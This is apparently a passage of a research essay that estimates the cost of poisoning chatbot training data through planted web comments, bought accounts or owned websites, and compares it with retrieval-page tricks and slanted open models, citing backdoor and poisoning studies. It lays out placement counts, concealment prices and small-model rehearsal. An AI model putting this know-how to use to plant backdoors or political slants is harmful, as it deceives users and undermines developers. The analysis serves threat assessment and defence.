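
Trying to plant a gibberish backdoor through web comments would cost an outsider between a few hundred dollars and tens of thousands. Nobody can estimate the cost of shifting a chatbot's answers about a contested national issue, because no experiment shows how many documents that would take, or whether any number would be enough after post-training. An outsider who wants to influence voters has cheaper options, such as publishing pages for chatbots to retrieve.

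### A formula for the cost of an attempt

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker must try by dividing the number of documents needed by the inclusion probability. Adding prices turns this into a cost:

cost = (*n*/*p*) × *c* + *W* + *H*.

Here *n* is the number of poisoned documents that must reach the training data, and *p* is the inclusion probability. *c* is the price of a placement, which is one attempt to put a text on a page. *W* is the cost of writing the texts. *H* is the cost of concealment, meaning the separate accounts and other precautions that keep anyone from tracing the placements to one source.

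| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, documents needed | Depends on the case | Measured, in models with at most 13 billion parameters |
| *p*, inclusion probability | 4% per comment, on pages that have comments | Measured for one public pipeline, assuming the comment appears and stays up until a crawler arrives |
| *c*, price of a placement | $0.05 | Market price on social media, assumed to hold for other websites |
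| *W*, writing | $5 per million tokens | Measured in the medical misinformation experiment |
| *H*, concealment | $0 to $0.26 per comment | Price of an account measured, number of accounts assumed |

*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which about €10, or just over $10, bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, so each placement cost five cents. Prices differ on blogs and news sites. Software can fill in an unguarded comment form for much less, while an attentive moderator may keep fake comments out no matter how much the buyer pays.

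Concealment mostly means buying accounts. Platforms usually send a text message to check that a new user has a real phone number, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell verifications that pass this check. The Cambridge researchers track the price of a verification on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, it averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

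The low estimates below exclude the cost of accounts. The high estimates include a new American account for every comment, which is more caution than most campaigns would take.

Writing a new text for every placement adds no more than 2% to any total below. Prices are still of the order that Alber and colleagues paid for their false medical articles. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million input tokens, and $0.75 for a smaller version. Output tokens cost more.

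### Four cases

| Case | Documents needed | Placements | Cost of an attempt | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense backdoor | 250 | 6,300 to 210,000 | $320 to $66,000 | Gibberish after the trigger, before any post-training |
| Backdoor that survives post-training | 2,500 to 500,000 | 63,000 to 12.6 million | $3,200 to $3.9 million | Success on 1.4% of requests at the low end, up to 93% at the high end |
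| Slant on an obscure subject | 5,000 to 10,000, borrowed from brand preferences | 130,000 to 260,000 | $6,400 to $82,000 | Shift of about 10 points before fine-tuning, 1.5 to 5.5 after |
| Slant on a contested national issue | | | | |

The table multiplies counts from some experiments by a survival rate from another, so it is only a rough guide to orders of magnitude. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka assembles a much longer chain of attack steps and declines to assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to the next. The survival rate used here may not carry over because Graf and colleagues measured the 4% with short comments, and a longer text or a page of gibberish might survive more or less often.

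The low figure for the nonsense backdoor is based on counting a short comment as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which were more than thirty times as long. The high figure is based on matching the total amount of text instead, which takes about 8,400 comments in the final data.

The second range is so wide because it runs from a backdoor with only a slight effect to one that usually works. Both ends come from experiments by Hu and colleagues that allowed 32 tries per request but used different triggers. An attacker who posted 12.6 million comments would also have trouble staying unnoticed, whatever the accounts cost.

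Nobody has tested planting an opinion on an obscure political subject during pretraining, so the third row is based on the experiment on car, aircraft and vaccine makers. The true number for the Harbour Party's toll bridge could be lower because so little other text mentions the bridge, but moderators would probably delete many of the thousands of off-topic comments about it.

The totals depend heavily on the inclusion probability. If spam filters and moderators leave only one comment in ten online until a crawler arrives, every cost in the table rises tenfold. If the developer also paraphrases its web pages, about a third of planted claims disappear, and the attacker needs about 50% more placements.

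An outsider with websites of their own can avoid paying for comments. If the Pravda network's main English site would contribute roughly 480 documents to a dataset like Dolma 3, ten sites of that size would supply nearly 5,000. At an assumed $15 a year for an ordinary domain name, the names would cost $150, plus hosting. (Carlini and colleagues' $60 estimate was for domains with images on a published list, so it isn't a price for planting text.)

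Publishing poisoned documents on one's own websites is far cheaper than planting them in comments, but developers can filter them out more easily. A developer can remove a whole site with one line in a blocklist, as the TildeOpen team did with the Pravda network. Comments are harder to remove because they are scattered over thousands of sites that the developer wants to keep.

### Why the low figures do not carry over to a national issue

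The last row of the table is empty because an attacker's documents would compete with other text on the same subject. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3's final mix, or 315,000, is about a national election. To write a tenth of all the documents on the subject, an attacker would have to get 35,000 into the data, which would take about 890,000 comments and cost $45,000 to $275,000. Writing half would take 8 million comments and cost $400,000 to $2.5 million.

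Even supplying a tenth of the text might have little effect, since false statements in that proportion rarely changed models' answers in Churina and colleagues' experiment. Opinions may behave differently from simple facts, and the one-in-10,000 figure is invented, so these sums illustrate the effect of competition and are not an estimate. They also leave out the Meadow Party's ability to buy comments, each of which would raise the number that Harbour's supporters need.

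Spending more might not overcome post-training at all, because planting a hundred times as much text made almost no lasting difference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. If the same is true of political opinions in commercial models, there may be no value of *n* that produces a large lasting shift, and the formula would not yield a cost.

An attacker also has to publish the documents months before anyone uses the model, so a campaign would have to choose its message before it knew what the election would be about. If the candidate withdrew or the issues changed, the planted text would stay the same.

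An attacker also can't test the attack on the real target beforehand, but could afford to test it on a small model. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run the public filtering tools on their own texts. Training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four machines with Nvidia H100 processors. If each machine had the usual eight, that is about 288 processor-hours, or under $900 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

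But such a rehearsal could easily mislead. Brand preferences survived fine-tuning less well in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors survived better, so an attacker would not know whether a result from a small model overstated or understated the effect in a larger one. Commercial developers also don't publish their filters or post-training data. After the release, the attacker could question the chatbot but, like any investigator, would struggle to tell the planted text's effect from everything else that had changed since the last version.

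### Why somebody might try anyway

An attempt could still be rational. The formula gives the cost of one attempt, and dividing that cost by the chance of success gives the average cost of a success. If a $50,000 campaign had a 1% chance of working, a success would cost $5 million on average. A state might pay that for lasting influence over a widely used chatbot. Nobody knows the real chance, and it could be zero.

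A failed attempt costs the attacker little beyond the money already spent. The pages can stay online for the next crawl, and because many developers use Common Crawl, the same page may enter several companies' training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets also offer more places to plant text. But their evidence that the number of documents needed barely changes as datasets grow comes from attacks that use rare triggers, so it supports the first row of the table better than the last.

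The main attraction of manipulating a model is the number of people it could reach. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, up from 200 million a year before. Most of them will never ask about a toll bridge, but if one in 10,000 asked about a planted subject in a given week, that would be 70,000 people, all of whom had chosen to ask and had no reason to suspect an advertisement.

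A slanted model can influence people who don't notice the slant. The same review includes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. But that model was deliberately and consistently slanted. A planted preference of two or three points, measured by comparing probabilities, would probably change far fewer minds.

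Later training may also help the attacker. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that almost never fired until harmless reinforcement learning strengthened them. The researchers planted these backdoors by poisoning less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. They used fine-tuning because it gave them more control, and they argue that a dormant backdoor from pretraining would behave the same way. But reinforcement learning did not noticeably strengthen the pretraining backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents, so an attacker could not count on this effect.

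### Cheaper ways to reach the same people

For an obscure subject, publishing a page for chatbots to retrieve is the better option in almost every respect. Somebody without a website could repeat Thomas Germain's hot-dog trick for under $20, at the assumed price of a domain name. They could question the chatbot the next morning to see whether the page had worked, and rewrite it if it hadn't.

The influence lasts only while the page stays up and the chatbot keeps selecting it. On a national issue, the page would also compete with thousands of others. In principle, poisoning has an advantage here because it could affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search, but there is no evidence that it works in that case.

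Fake accounts aimed at people are cheap too. The University of Cambridge page mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At the average price of $0.10 per X verification, accounts for a network that size would cost about $114. For €10, a buyer could get either 200 fake comments or around 90,000 fake views.

Political operators seem to be among the customers. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Accounts on these two services show a phone number, so a foreign campaign needs local numbers, which would explain the extra demand. The team found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where a campaign can use accounts registered anywhere.

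AI-written propaganda can also persuade people without entering a model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 8,221 participants in which such propaganda raised agreement with its claims by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. The report cautions that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that competing views may weaken the effect outside the laboratory. Poisoning a model is tempting because the developer would handle the distribution.

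Ordinary advertisements reach voters openly and directly, so they don't need to enter training data, and they almost never do. Many companies are also beginning to place sponsored content inside chatbot conversations, according to the same review. Where the rules allow political messages, the Harbour Party could pay to appear beside an answer about the bridge without changing the model.

An outsider could also release a slanted open model. Whoever fine-tunes a model controls every example, so the inclusion probability is effectively 100%, and they can test the slant before release. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's answers with 200 examples, which would cost less than a dollar to write at the price above. The obstacle is finding users. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite Meta's report that its Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times by March 2025, but a stranger's version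 would start with no downloads. A slanted model would matter most if another organisation, such as a newspaper, built a chatbot on it without checking it.

### How official bodies and researchers rate the threat

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines tampering as sabotage of models during their development, including planting backdoors, and states that its feasibility in practice "has not been established". Some researchers it cites expect hidden objectives to become more sophisticated and harder to detect as models improve, while others think that security measures will be enough. On AI manipulation more broadly, the report finds many documented attempts but little systematic evidence that they are widespread or work better than human-written material. Investigations by AI companies found few signs that people widely shared the content.

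The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned about poisoning for years. The Next Web's *LLMs prone to data poisoning and prompt injection risks, UK authority warns* (2023) reports that the agency warned organisations building language models into their products about both poisoning and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email.

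In December 2025 the agency issued a stronger warning about prompt injection alone, which may never be completely preventable, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025). The warning was about a different problem from training data, so it doesn't mean that the agency has stopped worrying about the latter. But the emphasis on prompt injection makes sense, if only because an attacker can try it today and see the result within minutes.

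In June 2026, a member of the UK parliament asked whether the government had assessed the risk of data poisoning to British AI systems. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the AI Security Institute's large study of backdoor poisoning (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is presumably the 250-document experiment, which didn't examine political opinions or the cost of getting text into a commercial model.

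Researchers who run poisoning experiments generally sound more worried. Graf and colleagues conclude that comments are a viable way to poison pretraining data at scale, and that an attacker could reach 250 documents by trying between 100,000 and a million pages. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Matsuoka takes a position between these and the international review, which he calls "neither dismissal nor prediction". In his scenario, hidden instructions turn many agents destructive at once. He considers each step technically credible, but found no public record of anyone carrying out the whole sequence by August 2026.

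These assessments conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. The experimenters have shown that individual steps work, while the international review is about whether anyone could complete all of them against a real developer. The experimenters' concern about a gibberish backdoor is reasonable, since an attempt costs little and only the later steps remain uncertain. For political opinions, Graf and colleagues' own fine-tuning results are a reason to side with the review.
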